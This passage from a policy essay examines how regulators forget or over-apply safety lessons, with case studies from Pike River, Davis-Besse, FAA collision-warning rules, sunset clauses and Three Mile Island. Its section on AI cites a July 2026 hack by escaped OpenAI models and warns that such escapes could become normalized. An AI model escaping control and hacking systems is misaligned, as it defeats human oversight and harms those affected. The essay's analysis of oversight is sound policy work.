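Several of the mechanisms above appear in her cases. For example, the board of Britain's financial regulator spent little time on whether banks were sound, because a bank failure seemed remote and complaints about mis-sold products arrived every day.

Pike River is the clearest case of forgetting. New Zealand had replaced detailed mining rules with general goals and left mine operators to decide how to meet them. The official inquiry found that the old rules were "based on many years of hard-won experience from past tragedies", and that their repeal left operators and inspectors "in limbo". The government had also cut the mining inspectorate's funding and merged it into the Department of Labour. The inspectors' new managers were generalists who did not understand how to inspect a mine, and at one point they restricted travel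 to mines on the North Island because the money came out of the South Island's budget.

If a reform meant to clear away outdated caution also removes useful rules, it will still seem to work for some years. But keeping old rules is not enough. Detailed American drilling rules stayed in force while the industry moved into deeper water and adopted methods that the rules did not cover.

Black's comparison can't show that forgetting is the more common failure, because she chose five cases in which everyone agrees that regulation failed. That choice excluded regulators who remembered their lessons and those who were far too strict. Some of the five cases did not involve forgetting. At Buncefield, the vapor exploded with a force that investigators still could not explain at the end of their inquiry, so regulators had no earlier lesson about it to forget.

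### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The NRC, which critics such as Scholl regard as far too cautious, has had a well-documented lapse. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of the acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the cooling water, which was under enormous pressure. Nobody was hurt, so this was a near miss.

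The NRC already knew about both parts of the problem. Leaking boric acid had corroded steel at other plants in the 1980s, and in 1988 the agency told operators to set up programs to find and stop such leaks. In 1991 cracks turned up in the same kind of nozzle at a French plant. But many engineers believed that acid on such a hot surface would dry out and do little damage. In 2001 the NRC asked plants at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so partly to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

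That September, an NRC task force reported that the agency, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to follow up properly on the lessons of earlier events. It also found problems that had come up in previous NRC reviews of other incidents, and recommended checking whether the fixes from those reviews had worked. The check showed that the agency had failed to carry out or maintain some of the fixes. The NRC then set up a permanent program to track its major lessons.

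The Davis-Besse case makes it hard to describe the NRC as simply too cautious or too forgetful. The agency had a thick rulebook and a specific warning about boric acid, yet it gave the plant extra time to run with a hole growing in its reactor lid.

### The warning system the FAA kept turning down

The longest-running dispute behind the Washington collision is about a technology called ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In lets other aircraft receive those broadcasts, show nearby traffic to their pilots and sound an alert. Since January 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out in the busiest airspace, but it has never required ADS-B In.

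The NTSB first asked for collision-avoidance equipment on all civil aircraft after a 1969 collision in Indiana killed 83 people. According to Homendy, it took two more decades and an act of Congress before the FAA introduced the system that airliners carry now. That system gave the crew over Washington about 20 seconds' warning, but the alert, "Traffic, traffic", didn't indicate where to look. The system can also order pilots to climb or descend, but its designers had disabled those orders near the ground to prevent false alarms.

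The NTSB has pressed for ADS-B In since February 2008, when the FAA was preparing the rule published as *Automatic Dependent Surveillance--Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements* (2010). After two sightseeing planes collided at Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, killing six people, the NTSB asked for the equipment on air tours in crowded areas. According to The Air Current, the FAA first agreed that such systems "contribute to aviation safety", but preferred to encourage voluntary use because a rule could "take several years". When the NTSB objected, the FAA replied almost a year and a half later that existing requirements were adequate. It repeated this in November 2024, less than three months before the January 2025 collision.

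NTSB simulations suggest that ADS-B In could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact and shown them where to look. At a hearing after the accident, a senior FAA official said the agency now supported requiring it. In May 2026 the FAA wrote that it would begin rulemaking on equipment, but added that Congress might dictate the timing or the approach.

In September 2026 the NTSB judged the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations after the collision to be unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The NTSB faulted the response on ADS-B In because the FAA had still not said whether it would write a rule requiring it. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had said in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The NTSB uses "unacceptable" when an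 agency disagrees, offers a substitute that the board thinks won't work, or takes too long, so the FAA did not necessarily reject all 11 recommendations.

On December 7, 2026, congressional negotiators announced a final agreement on a bill that would require ADS-B In (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). The deadline is 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). If the bill passes and the date holds, the requirement will take effect 23 years after the NTSB began asking for it.

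### Whether the FAA had good reasons

An agency can reject a recommendation without having forgotten anything. The NTSB does not have to show that its recommendations are worth their cost, while the FAA normally has to justify an expensive rule. When the FAA proposed the ADS-B Out rule, it estimated that wider use of ADS-B In could bring $3.9 billion in extra benefits, or $1.0 billion when discounted at 7 percent a year. But it declined to estimate what the equipment would cost aircraft owners, because nobody had yet specified in enough detail what the equipment had to do. In 2012 the agency asked its ADS-B In Aviation Rulemaking Committee how to design a requirement whose benefits would exceed its costs before 2035. An agency that asks that question has considered the idea and doubts that it will pay for itself soon.

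Homendy calls the cost objection inaccurate. She told senators that even the oldest small planes could have ADS-B In with a phone or tablet, a headset and a receiver costing a few hundred dollars, and that American Airlines had already fitted it to more than 300 jets. But the board warned in its accident report that tablets, the cheaper option, are no substitute for a display built into the cockpit. The helicopter's pilots had tablets that could show traffic, but investigators thought the pilots were probably too busy flying low at night to look at them.

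The benefits are uncertain too. Homendy counts 281 deaths since 2008 in midair collisions and similar events, or about 16 a year, and ADS-B In would not have prevented all of them. The system also works best when every aircraft broadcasts its position, and the Black Hawk was not doing so by ADS-B that night.

The FAA's early caution therefore looks defensible, but its answer in November 2024 is much harder to defend. According to the NTSB's account, the agency said then that current requirements were sufficient for safety, not that the equipment cost too much. At the time, it had years of data on close encounters near Washington and had not used them to measure the risk. A regulator can reasonably refuse a precaution after weighing the danger against the cost, but the FAA had not properly weighed the danger.

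The FAA moved much faster on cheaper measures. On March 11, 2025, the NTSB asked the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever certain runways were in use. Within three days the FAA had taken that stretch off the charts, which the board said went further than it had asked. By May 2026 the FAA said it had fully dealt with seven recommendations and would finish more than half by the end of 2027. One would expect more delay on the equipment rule, whether the cause is forgetting, cost or the slow procedure for making big rules.

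### Studies of learning and forgetting

Some researchers have tried to measure how fast organizations forget, which single cases can't show. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the worldwide record of orbital rocket launches, in which every attempt has a known outcome, to compare how an organization's past successes and failures affected its later performance. Failures improved performance more than successes did, and knowledge from failures faded more slowly. How much an organization learned from a failure depended partly on how large the failure was.

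These results only partly support the forgetting view. If the lessons of failure last longest, organizations should be least likely to forget a major disaster. They are more likely to overlook near misses, which people tend to record as successes. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Atlantis* during launch and hit one of its boosters. The mission went well and NASA kept flying. Two launches later, foam struck the wing of *Columbia*, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. NASA had been through the *Challenger* inquiry only seventeen years earlier.

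*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, reports a cycle among drug companies. After a serious error, a company focused on safety. Over time, its attention shifted back to other goals, such as innovation, and it became more prone to another serious error. This is close to what the forgetting view predicts, and it suggests that an organization can be too cautious and too careless at different points in the same cycle.

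Neither study measured regulators, whose incentives differ. A drug company profits from turning its attention back to new products, but an FDA reviewer does not, so a regulator might forget more slowly than the companies it oversees. However, to learn about failures, a regulator depends on company reports and on inspectors it may not be able to afford, whereas a rocket maker sees its own failures directly.

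### The same argument applied to AI

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same kind of drift. They compare *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and find four shared conditions. The organizations were under pressure to deliver, they treated past success as proof of safety, warnings did not reach the people who could act on them, and outside overseers had grown too close to the organizations they were supposed to check. Boeing employees, for example, did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers.

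They argue that all four conditions now exist in AI. Companies race each other to release models, and each model that causes no disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests on the next. Safety researchers may find a problem but lack the authority to delay a release. The companies also write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies. If they are right, a company could complete every step of its safety process and still drift toward an accident, because people would gradually come to accept worse results.

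The word "forgetting" also fits AI slightly less well than the older cases. NASA had established procedures to drift away from, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. AI companies have few settled standards, so whatever they do now tends to become the standard. Getting used to warning signs before anyone has learned from them is a greater danger for these companies than losing old lessons. Barkett and colleagues cite the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's escaped models. If nothing worse follows from a few such escapes, people may start to see them as a normal part of testing.

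The evidence that this is already happening is thin. The three historical cases all ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. The signs of drift they cite in AI include resignations by safety researchers and changes to companies' safety policies, which could equally come from organizations learning as they go. They also note that AI developers talk about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage.

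They propose a way to tell learning from drift. If companies were learning, their safety policies would change after new findings about safety. If they were drifting, the policies would become more permissive after competitive events such as a rival's release. Many of these policies and their earlier versions are public, so an outside researcher could check.

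## The view that good design can give both memory and speed

People who hold the third view think an agency can have a better memory for disasters without being slower to approve products. They reject the idea that less forgetting must mean more caution, although Denrell and March's forgetful learner, who tries the hot stove again, fits that idea. In their view, forgetting and excess caution have different causes. Staff turnover and unheeded warnings lead to forgetting, while blame and a lack of evidence about whatever the agency has turned down lead to excess caution. Writing down the reason for a rule doesn't make officials more afraid of blame, and gathering evidence about refused products doesn't make anyone forget, so lawmakers could work on both problems at once.

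### Programs that revise their own rules

American presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their existing rules. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) found that only Bush's 90-day review in 1992 had left a public record of its results. An economist who had advised on that reform effort later had trouble naming specific changes it produced.

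The three researchers then searched for federal programs that routinely revised their rules. They use the term "planned adaptation" for a program in which the government has committed in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and somebody is gathering new evidence for that purpose.

The researchers collected 32 initiatives. They excluded more than half, either because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because the initiatives had made no substantive change to any rule. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. The FAA had also planned to ask the public to nominate its three worst rules, but the researchers found no confirmation that it did. Some of the remaining programs changed rules without studying their effects, and others did the reverse. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies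 of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used one to adjust a rule.

Five programs were left.

| Program | Who gathers the evidence | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scientists, checked by an outside committee | EPA policy officials |
| Aviation safety | NTSB | FAA |
| Drug safety after approval | FDA safety staff, mostly from doctors' reports | FDA |
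| Human nutrition standards | Panels of the National Academies, a private scientific body | Agencies that write food labels and dietary advice |
| Animal nutrition standards | Panels of the National Academies | State governments, which regulate animal feed |

The air program is the most fully developed. Congress told the EPA to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarize the research on a pollutant, and the outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider whether to change the standard. The EPA has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it has completed reviews for all six pollutants. It relaxed some standards, which critics of regulation say hardly ever happens, and tightened others.

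Congress also paid for ten years of research on airborne particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. The EPA had begun by regulating visible smoke, but its understanding of the danger became more accurate over time. When studies showed that smaller particles did more of the harm, it changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometers across, and later added limits on those under 2.5.

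McCray and colleagues found two features that the five programs shared. Each separated the people who assessed the evidence from the people who decided whether to change the rule, and outsiders such as Congress had usually imposed the arrangement on the agency. Agency officials had reasons to resist revisiting rules. They told the researchers that their budgets barely covered writing new ones. An agency that often revises its rules can also look weak, and a company may not see why it should obey a rule that the agency might soon soften. Even lobbyists showed little interest in reopening old rules. The researchers guess that companies would rather keep a poor rule than have their plans upset by changes to it.

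The five successes can't prove that separation was the cause, because the survey did not check how many of the failed initiatives also had it. The survey also counted any program that revised its rules as a success, whether or not the revisions helped. It is better evidence for its more pessimistic finding that an order to review old rules usually fails unless somebody pays for new evidence and somebody else can force a decision.

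The drug program was the weakest of the five because it relied on busy doctors to notice and report side effects. After the painkiller Vioxx turned out to have serious side effects, an expert panel proposed in 2006 that the FDA review everything known about each new drug five years after it went on sale. The office that had approved the drug would share authority over it with a separate safety office, so officials would no longer be the only judges of their own approvals.

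Kenneth Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes a more ambitious version called adaptive licensing. The agency approves a drug earlier, but only for the patients who stand to gain most, and follows them through registries and health records. It changes the license as evidence comes in. This deals directly with the hot stove effect, because the agency learns about a drug that it would otherwise have kept off the market. Adaptive licensing works only if the agency is willing to withdraw a license that patients and companies have come to depend on. It also offers little protection if the first accident could be a catastrophe.

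### Separating the investigator from the rule-writer

When an approved aircraft crashes, the agency that approved it has a reason to blame the pilot. The 1975 law that made the NTSB fully independent followed a dispute of this kind over cargo doors that had failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners. Critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had all resisted the NTSB's recommendations for fixing the doors. FAA staff may still help investigate a crash, but the NTSB excludes them from deciding the probable cause.

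A separate investigator also gives the government a second source of institutional memory. The NTSB keeps its own database of accidents and publishes a list of the safety improvements it most wants. It kept asking for ADS-B In regardless of any changes in the FAA's leadership, staff or position on the technology.

An agency can ignore an investigator who has no power to give orders. Even so, authorities had adopted over 80 percent of the NTSB's more than 10,000 recommendations, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited by McCray and colleagues. That is a good record, but the figure counts a revised checklist the same as an expensive new device for every aircraft, and the ADS-B In dispute suggests that costly recommendations are less likely to be adopted. Giving the investigator power to write the rules would solve this problem but bring back the original one, because the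 investigator would have to judge its own rules after the next accident.

A milder remedy is a deadline after which the decision can move to another body. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* describes one in a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. If the Department of Labor has not decided a whistleblower's case within 180 days, the whistleblower can take it to federal court. Congress could set a similar deadline for safety recommendations, sending any that an agency leaves unanswered for a year to an outside panel or a congressional hearing. The agency could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to give its reasons on the record.

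Independent investigators do much less about excess caution. The NTSB investigates airliner crashes, but nobody investigates why a safer airliner reached the market five years late. Investigators could also examine long delays and refusals, but they would have to estimate how many people were harmed by not having a product, which Peltzman's critics showed is hard to do.

### Reviews and expiry dates

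A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the agency acts to keep it, whereas a rule under ordinary retrospective review stays in force unless the agency changes it. Officials who fear blame for lifting a restriction can therefore let it expire instead.

Australia has tried this nationally. Since 2003, regulations made by the federal government have expired after about ten years unless the government remakes them. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025), agencies should repeal regulations they no longer need rather than wait for them to expire, and can ask for a deferral if they need more time.

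The agencies with the most to review have used exemptions to avoid expiry dates. Stephen Argument, in *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?*, traces how the exemptions grew. The original act exempted 50 types of regulation and let ministers add others. The ministers' list began with six classes and had reached 58 when the government reorganized the system about a decade later. In 2016 the government exempted all of the Migration Regulations, a huge body of rules on who can get a visa and on what terms. The minister said that remaking them would cost a great deal and improve them little, because his department already kept them up to date. Argument, who had advised the Senate committee that questioned the exemption, replied that if the rules really were up to date, remaking them should not take much work. The department promised instead to review the rules every ten years, but it had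 no duty to publish its findings.

Other Australian regulations were so clearly obsolete that nobody needed to review them one by one. In 2012 the government introduced a bill to repeal about 12,000 of them at once (Penny Wong, *Gillard Government Cuts Red Tape*, 2012).

American states have used sunset laws since Colorado passed one in 1976, mostly to put whole agencies up for renewal. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes a study of about 60 years of state data, in which the average state that adopted such a law was 27 percent richer per person within ten years than it would otherwise have been. That effect is too large to plausibly come from cutting state boards, and the estimate shrinks when the researchers leave out states that lack a good match for comparison. Their account of the reviews themselves is easier to believe. The first round cleared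 out a backlog of agencies and programs of little value, and after that agencies learned how to get through reviews, which became routine. Only four states had put expiry dates on the rules themselves, so there is little evidence on how well that works.

Expiry dates also give people something to bargain with. Research described by the Mercatus Center suggests that state legislatures use sunset reviews to gain influence over boards that answer to the governor. A company that dislikes a safety rule would get a new chance to lobby against it every few years, while the people the rule protects may not know it exists. Supporters of expiry dates could reply that companies lobby over old rules anyway, and a fixed date with a public comment period at least lets their opponents prepare.

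The concern about staff time is harder to answer. In the last weeks of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that would have required it to assess most of its regulations every ten years. Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* explains that a regulation with a significant effect on small businesses would have expired if the department missed the deadline for reviewing it. The rule covered thousands of regulations. If there were 3,000, the department would have had to assess 300 a year, or more than one every working day. Under President Biden, the department rejected the rule before it took effect. According to DLA Piper (2022), it objected that a regulation could lapse because of missed paperwork, without anyone considering its importance to public health.

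### The rule about aircraft hitting reactors

The largest recent American experiment began in April 2025, when President Trump ordered several agencies to put expiry dates on their energy regulations. Resources' *If Then Sunsetting Energy Regulations* notes that the order exempted permitting programs authorized by statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) concluded that the vast majority of its regulations fell outside the order, because they were part of licensing or were required by law. Most of the regulations that the commission did give expiry dates were unused or duplicates. They included a fast-track hearing procedure that nobody had ever used, a procedure for judging reactor sites last used in the 1970s, and several copies of the same record-keeping requirement.

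The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity markets and pipelines, chose 53 regulations to expire. None was a significant regulation from the last 25 years, according to observers quoted in the R Street Institute's *FERC to sunset 53 regulations under Trump executive order*. The Department of Energy issued its own sunset rule in May 2026 and withdrew it after critics objected, though it may try again through the slower ordinary procedure (Foley & Lardner, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026). So far, expiry dates have mostly applied to rules that were doing neither good nor harm.

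The NRC removed one important rule from its list. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, people asked what a hijacked airliner would do to a nuclear plant. Since 2009, companies designing new reactors have had to show that after such an impact the core would stay cooled or the containment (the strong building around the reactor) would stay intact. In December 2025 the NRC proposed to let this rule expire, stating without supporting detail that its cost was no longer worth the gain in safety. After receiving six critical comments, including from the states of Nevada and New York, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) took the rule off the list in January.

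The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reinstated the rule in April with a fuller argument. Under *The Sunset Rule* (2026), the aircraft requirement ends on April 8, 2027, unless the agency extends it for up to five years. Before then, the NRC must publish a full cost-benefit analysis and ask for public comment on it.

One of the NRC's reasons for dropping the rule is that airports are now more secure and cockpit doors much stronger, so a hijacker is less likely to get control of an airliner. That may well be right, but those precautions were also lessons of the same attacks, and the NRC doesn't control them. If airlines or airport staff grew lax about them in twenty years, people might not remember that reactor designers had relied on them.

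A quiet period is poor evidence that the danger has passed, just as the shuttle's safe flights before *Challenger* were. A reviewer who asks only whether anything has gone wrong lately will nearly always conclude that the rule can be dropped. The reviewer needs to know how the accident would happen, whether that is still possible, and what else would now help prevent it.

### Keeping the reasons with the rule

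The aircraft case also shows how a written record lets an agency check its earlier assumptions. In 2009 the NRC published the assumptions behind its estimate of the rule's cost. It expected few applications for new plants in the next twenty years, and it assumed they would be for large reactors whose thick containment would resist an impact anyway, so the main cost would be the assessment. In 2026 the NRC could see that these assumptions had failed. Companies had applied to build more plants than expected, and many now proposed small reactors that may not have such a containment, which would make protection against aircraft much more expensive.

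Because these reasons are public, others can challenge them. A reactor without a thick containment costs more to protect, but an airliner might also do it more damage, so the rule's benefit may have risen along with its cost. The NRC answers that the newer designs are smaller and have more safety built in, which offsets the problem "at least partially". It is unclear whether that is enough, because the agency did not quantify the benefits in 2009 and has not published an estimate since.

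A public register would collect this information for every safety rule, so outsiders would no longer have to search old notices for it. Each entry would list the accident that led to the rule, the chain of events the rule is meant to break, the assumptions about risk and cost, and the evidence that would justify changing the rule. If the entry for the Washington helicopter route had stated that the altitude limit did not keep helicopters clear of airliners, the three Army pilots who thought it did could have looked it up. Entries would stay in the register after a rule lapsed. The entry for the aircraft rule could record that the NRC had relied on cockpit doors and airport security, and that the agency should reconsider if either got worse.

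The register is mostly an idea, and the NRC's program for tracking major lessons after Davis-Besse resembles it only in a limited way. One weakness is that agencies would write their own entries, and an agency that adopted a rule in a panic or as part of a political bargain is unlikely to say so. Another is that some rules, such as the requirement that drugs be effective, have several causes. Even an accurate register could go unread, as the FAA's data on close calls near Washington more or less did. The register would be most useful if certain events required people to read it, such as a scheduled review or an application to use a new technology.

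### Rules that set a result

Agencies would have fewer outdated rules to review if their rules stated the result a company must achieve and left the method open. The NRC's aircraft requirement, for example, didn't tell designers how thick to make a wall. Under such a rule, a company with a better method can use it without waiting for the agency to amend the rule.

However, when a rule sets only a goal, an inspector has to be able to tell whether the company has met it, and before the Pike River explosion New Zealand had only two inspectors for all its mines. A detailed rule also preserves the lessons of past accidents, so a mine manager can apply them without having studied the accidents, while a manager given only a goal must work out the dangers again. An agency can keep those lessons by publishing the old detailed rule as one accepted way to meet the goal and letting companies propose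 others.

For AI, nobody has settled how to measure the results. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a drug company can use established science to decide which risks to test for and how to analyze a trial. AI developers have no equivalent, and governments have largely let developers and industry bodies decide how much risk is acceptable.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a system they call regulatory markets. The government would set a required outcome, for instance that an AI model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than it is without AI. Private firms would compete to work out the necessary tests and precautions, and each AI developer would have to choose one of these firms and meet its requirements. The government would license the firms and could judge them by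 whether their methods achieved the outcome. Hadfield argues that this would let the public decide how much risk is acceptable, while competition improved the technical methods.

The developers would choose their own examiners, though, and an examiner who wants customers has a reason to be lenient. The government could take away a lenient examiner's license, but it would have to notice the leniency in time. For self-driving cars, one of Hadfield's examples, it could compare accident rates with those of human drivers, because cars have enough minor accidents to count. Biological attacks are too rare for such a comparison, so a lenient examiner and a strict one could have identical records for years.

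### Inspectors who stay with one company

Some regulators assign staff permanently to a single company. The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people, each supervising only one of the eight largest American banks. Such supervisors can demand almost any document and question company staff about their decisions. Large banks also send them daily, weekly and monthly reports.

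Close supervision should help against both failures. A supervisor who sees a company every week may notice people getting used to a warning sign, which an annual inspection could miss. Supervisors also have discretion, so they can tell a bank to fix a problem without waiting years for a new rule, and can ease off once the bank has fixed it. Close supervision is expensive, so governments tend to reserve it for industries with few companies, where accidents can do great harm. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so an AI agency could afford it too. The agency might not need to base staff in the companies' offices, since British bank supervisors generally don't work from the banks they supervise.

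The best-known danger is capture, in which regulators come to serve the company they regulate. A supervisor may hope for a well-paid job there, or may come to trust its staff too much, as British supervisors did at the Royal Bank of Scotland. Discretion makes capture easier, and so does secrecy, because outsiders can't check supervisors' judgment when supervisors have promised to keep what they learn confidential. Stationing inspectors on site doesn't guarantee that they will catch problems either. The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor lid.

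Agencies defend themselves by making former supervisors wait before they can join the company, and by sending other teams to examine the same issue across several companies. These cross-company reviews can also detect dangers that arise between companies, which bank supervisors largely missed before the 2008 financial crisis. Many agencies move supervisors to a different company every five years or so. This brings a new perspective but loses some of the knowledge that justified permanent supervision, so agencies that rotate their staff need, more than most, to write down what those staff know.

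### Who keeps the arrangements going

All these arrangements need money and political support long after the memory of a disaster fades. Asterisk argues that AI oversight should rest on statutes and be spread over several bodies, since President Biden's executive order on AI lasted only until the first week of the next administration. But a statute isn't enough without continued funding. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to have its own source of expert advice, and stopped funding it in 1995.

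The programs that McCray and colleagues studied had similarly mixed fortunes. Scientists used to revise the nutrition standards about every five years, but the program lost its core funding in 1995, and since then they have revised them only when enough agencies agree to pay. The EPA's air reviews have continued, though late and under protest, because Congress wrote the deadline into law and outsiders could sue when the EPA missed it.

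## What nuclear regulators and operators learned from Three Mile Island

American nuclear regulators and operators tried several of these arrangements after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC stationed inspectors at every plant and opened an office to study what went wrong at reactors, and the companies that ran the plants set up a body to inspect one another. About a hundred reactors kept running for decades, so researchers can examine how the lessons were applied and whether the plants became safer.

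### A stuck valve and a misleading light

Three Mile Island's second reactor, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, had been in commercial service for three months. Like most American reactors, it kept its cooling water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. Before dawn on March 28, the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped. The generators could no longer remove enough heat from the reactor, so the pressure rose and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds.

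The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Reactor fuel needs that water even after a shutdown because it keeps giving off heat. A light in the control room had gone out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but the light only showed whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open.

A second misleading reading, the water level in a tank called the pressurizer, made the accident worse. The operators relied on this level because they had no gauge for the water around the fuel. The tank was connected to the reactor's cooling pipes, and steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into it, so the level there rose even as the reactor emptied. Trained to avoid overfilling the system, the operators cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Much of the core boiled dry,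 and about half the core melted. According to the NRC, nobody died or was injured.

If the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, the fuel would probably have stayed covered. But a light and a gauge both suggested the opposite of what was happening, and nobody had trained the operators for this kind of slow leak.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, almost the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where workers found the hole in the reactor lid in 2002. According to the NRC's description of the 1977 event, a false signal cut off the water to one steam generator, and the relief valve opened and closed nine times before it stuck open. The pressure soon fell so far that the water in the reactor reached its boiling point, and the water level in the pressurizer rose to its maximum. After 20 to 25 minutes (accounts differ), an operator realized that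 the valve was stuck and shut a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, so the fuel had little heat to give off and was not damaged.

Babcock & Wilcox had designed the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. One of its engineers noticed that the Davis-Besse operators had cut back their emergency cooling, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the engineer wrote a memo urging the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none in that time. NRC staff also knew about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, but the agency did not warn the other plants.

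So someone had worked out what this near miss meant and written it down, but nobody had the job of making sure the warning reached the people who needed it, and the lesson went unlearned. This differs somewhat from the forgetting described earlier, since eighteen months is too short for experienced staff to retire. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012) finds that all three major nuclear power accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011) had precursors of this sort, though often at another plant or in another country.

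Precursors are much easier to pick out after an accident than before it. *Managing Safety‐Related Disruptions* (Blanco, Caro and Corbett, 2019) analyzed more than 25,000 records of safety-related incidents at American plants between 1985 and 1998. That is about 1,800 a year, and someone has to decide which few deserve an urgent message to every other plant.

### What the president's commission concluded

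Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny commission blamed people and organizations more than machinery, which was a rebuke to the NRC's approach to safety. According to the NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of its reactor regulation, the agency and its predecessor had concentrated on design and construction and had no comprehensive system for regulating how companies ran their plants. One of their most publicized safety controversies, in 1973, was over whether emergency cooling systems would work after a serious leak, but at Three Mile Island the system worked until the operators cut it back.

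The commission concluded that the NRC, led by five commissioners, was not organized or managed well enough to pursue safety effectively. It wanted Congress to replace them with a single administrator from outside the agency, whom the president could remove. Four of the five commissioners then serving opposed this. Carter instead gave the chairman more authority over staff and emergencies. A bill for a single administrator passed the Senate in 1988, but the House did not act on it, according to *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission*, a review the NRC published ten years after the accident.

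The commission also wanted a permanent committee of outsiders to watch the NRC and the industry and report to the president and Congress every year. Carter set one up in March 1980 under Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona. It issued a report in July 1981, and the government then abolished it.

In 1984, Congress told the NRC to study whether a separate organization should investigate serious events at reactors. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which did the study, judged the NRC's investigations technically competent but recommended an office, established by law, whose director would report straight to the commissioners. The NRC decided it didn't need one, so nuclear power never got an equivalent of the NTSB. The NRC had opened its Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data in 1979 because of the accident, and it considered that office independent enough. The office was separate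 from the staff who licensed reactors, but both answered to the same executive director.

Two of the commission's other requests bear directly on excess caution. It asked the NRC to reevaluate its existing rules periodically, and to adopt a presumption in favor of any safety improvement whose costs did not clearly outweigh its benefits. Critics of caution would welcome the first request but not the second. The NRC agreed with the presumption. It interpreted the law as barring it from considering cost when deciding what "adequate protection" of the public required, but allowing it to consider cost when asking for more than that.

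### From recommendations to requirements

In May 1980 the NRC combined the findings of the Kemeny commission and other inquiries into an Action Plan. The plan's tasks included operator training, relief valves, emergency planning, enforcement and the agency's own management. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 176 items in one report and 177 in another.

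Many of these items were plans to study something. In November 1980 the NRC sent companies a narrower set that the commissioners had approved for plants to carry out. The NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), usually known by its number, NUREG-0737, gave the schedule for each item, the plants it applied to and the way NRC staff would review the work. Most of the main changes can be traced to something that went wrong:

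| What went wrong | What the NRC or the companies changed |
|---|---|
| The light did not show the valve's real position | Plants had to install a direct indication of whether relief valves were open |
| Operators misread the state of the reactor | Training in diagnosing faults, practice on simulators, harder license exams and a technical adviser on each shift |
| The control room was confusing | Reviews of control-room layout and a single display of the most important safety readings |
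| The warning from Davis-Besse did not spread | NRC and industry offices to study operating experience and circulate it |
| Local authorities were poorly prepared | New emergency plans, with exercises every two years |

These are lessons by the definition used here, and they came quickly, but the effort was harder to sustain. GAO's *Problems and Delays Overshadow NRC's Initial Success in Improving Reactor Operators' Capabilities* (1982) judged that the NRC's first, interim measures had made plants safer in the short term, but that its work on operators then slowed. An industry body took over much of the longer-term program.

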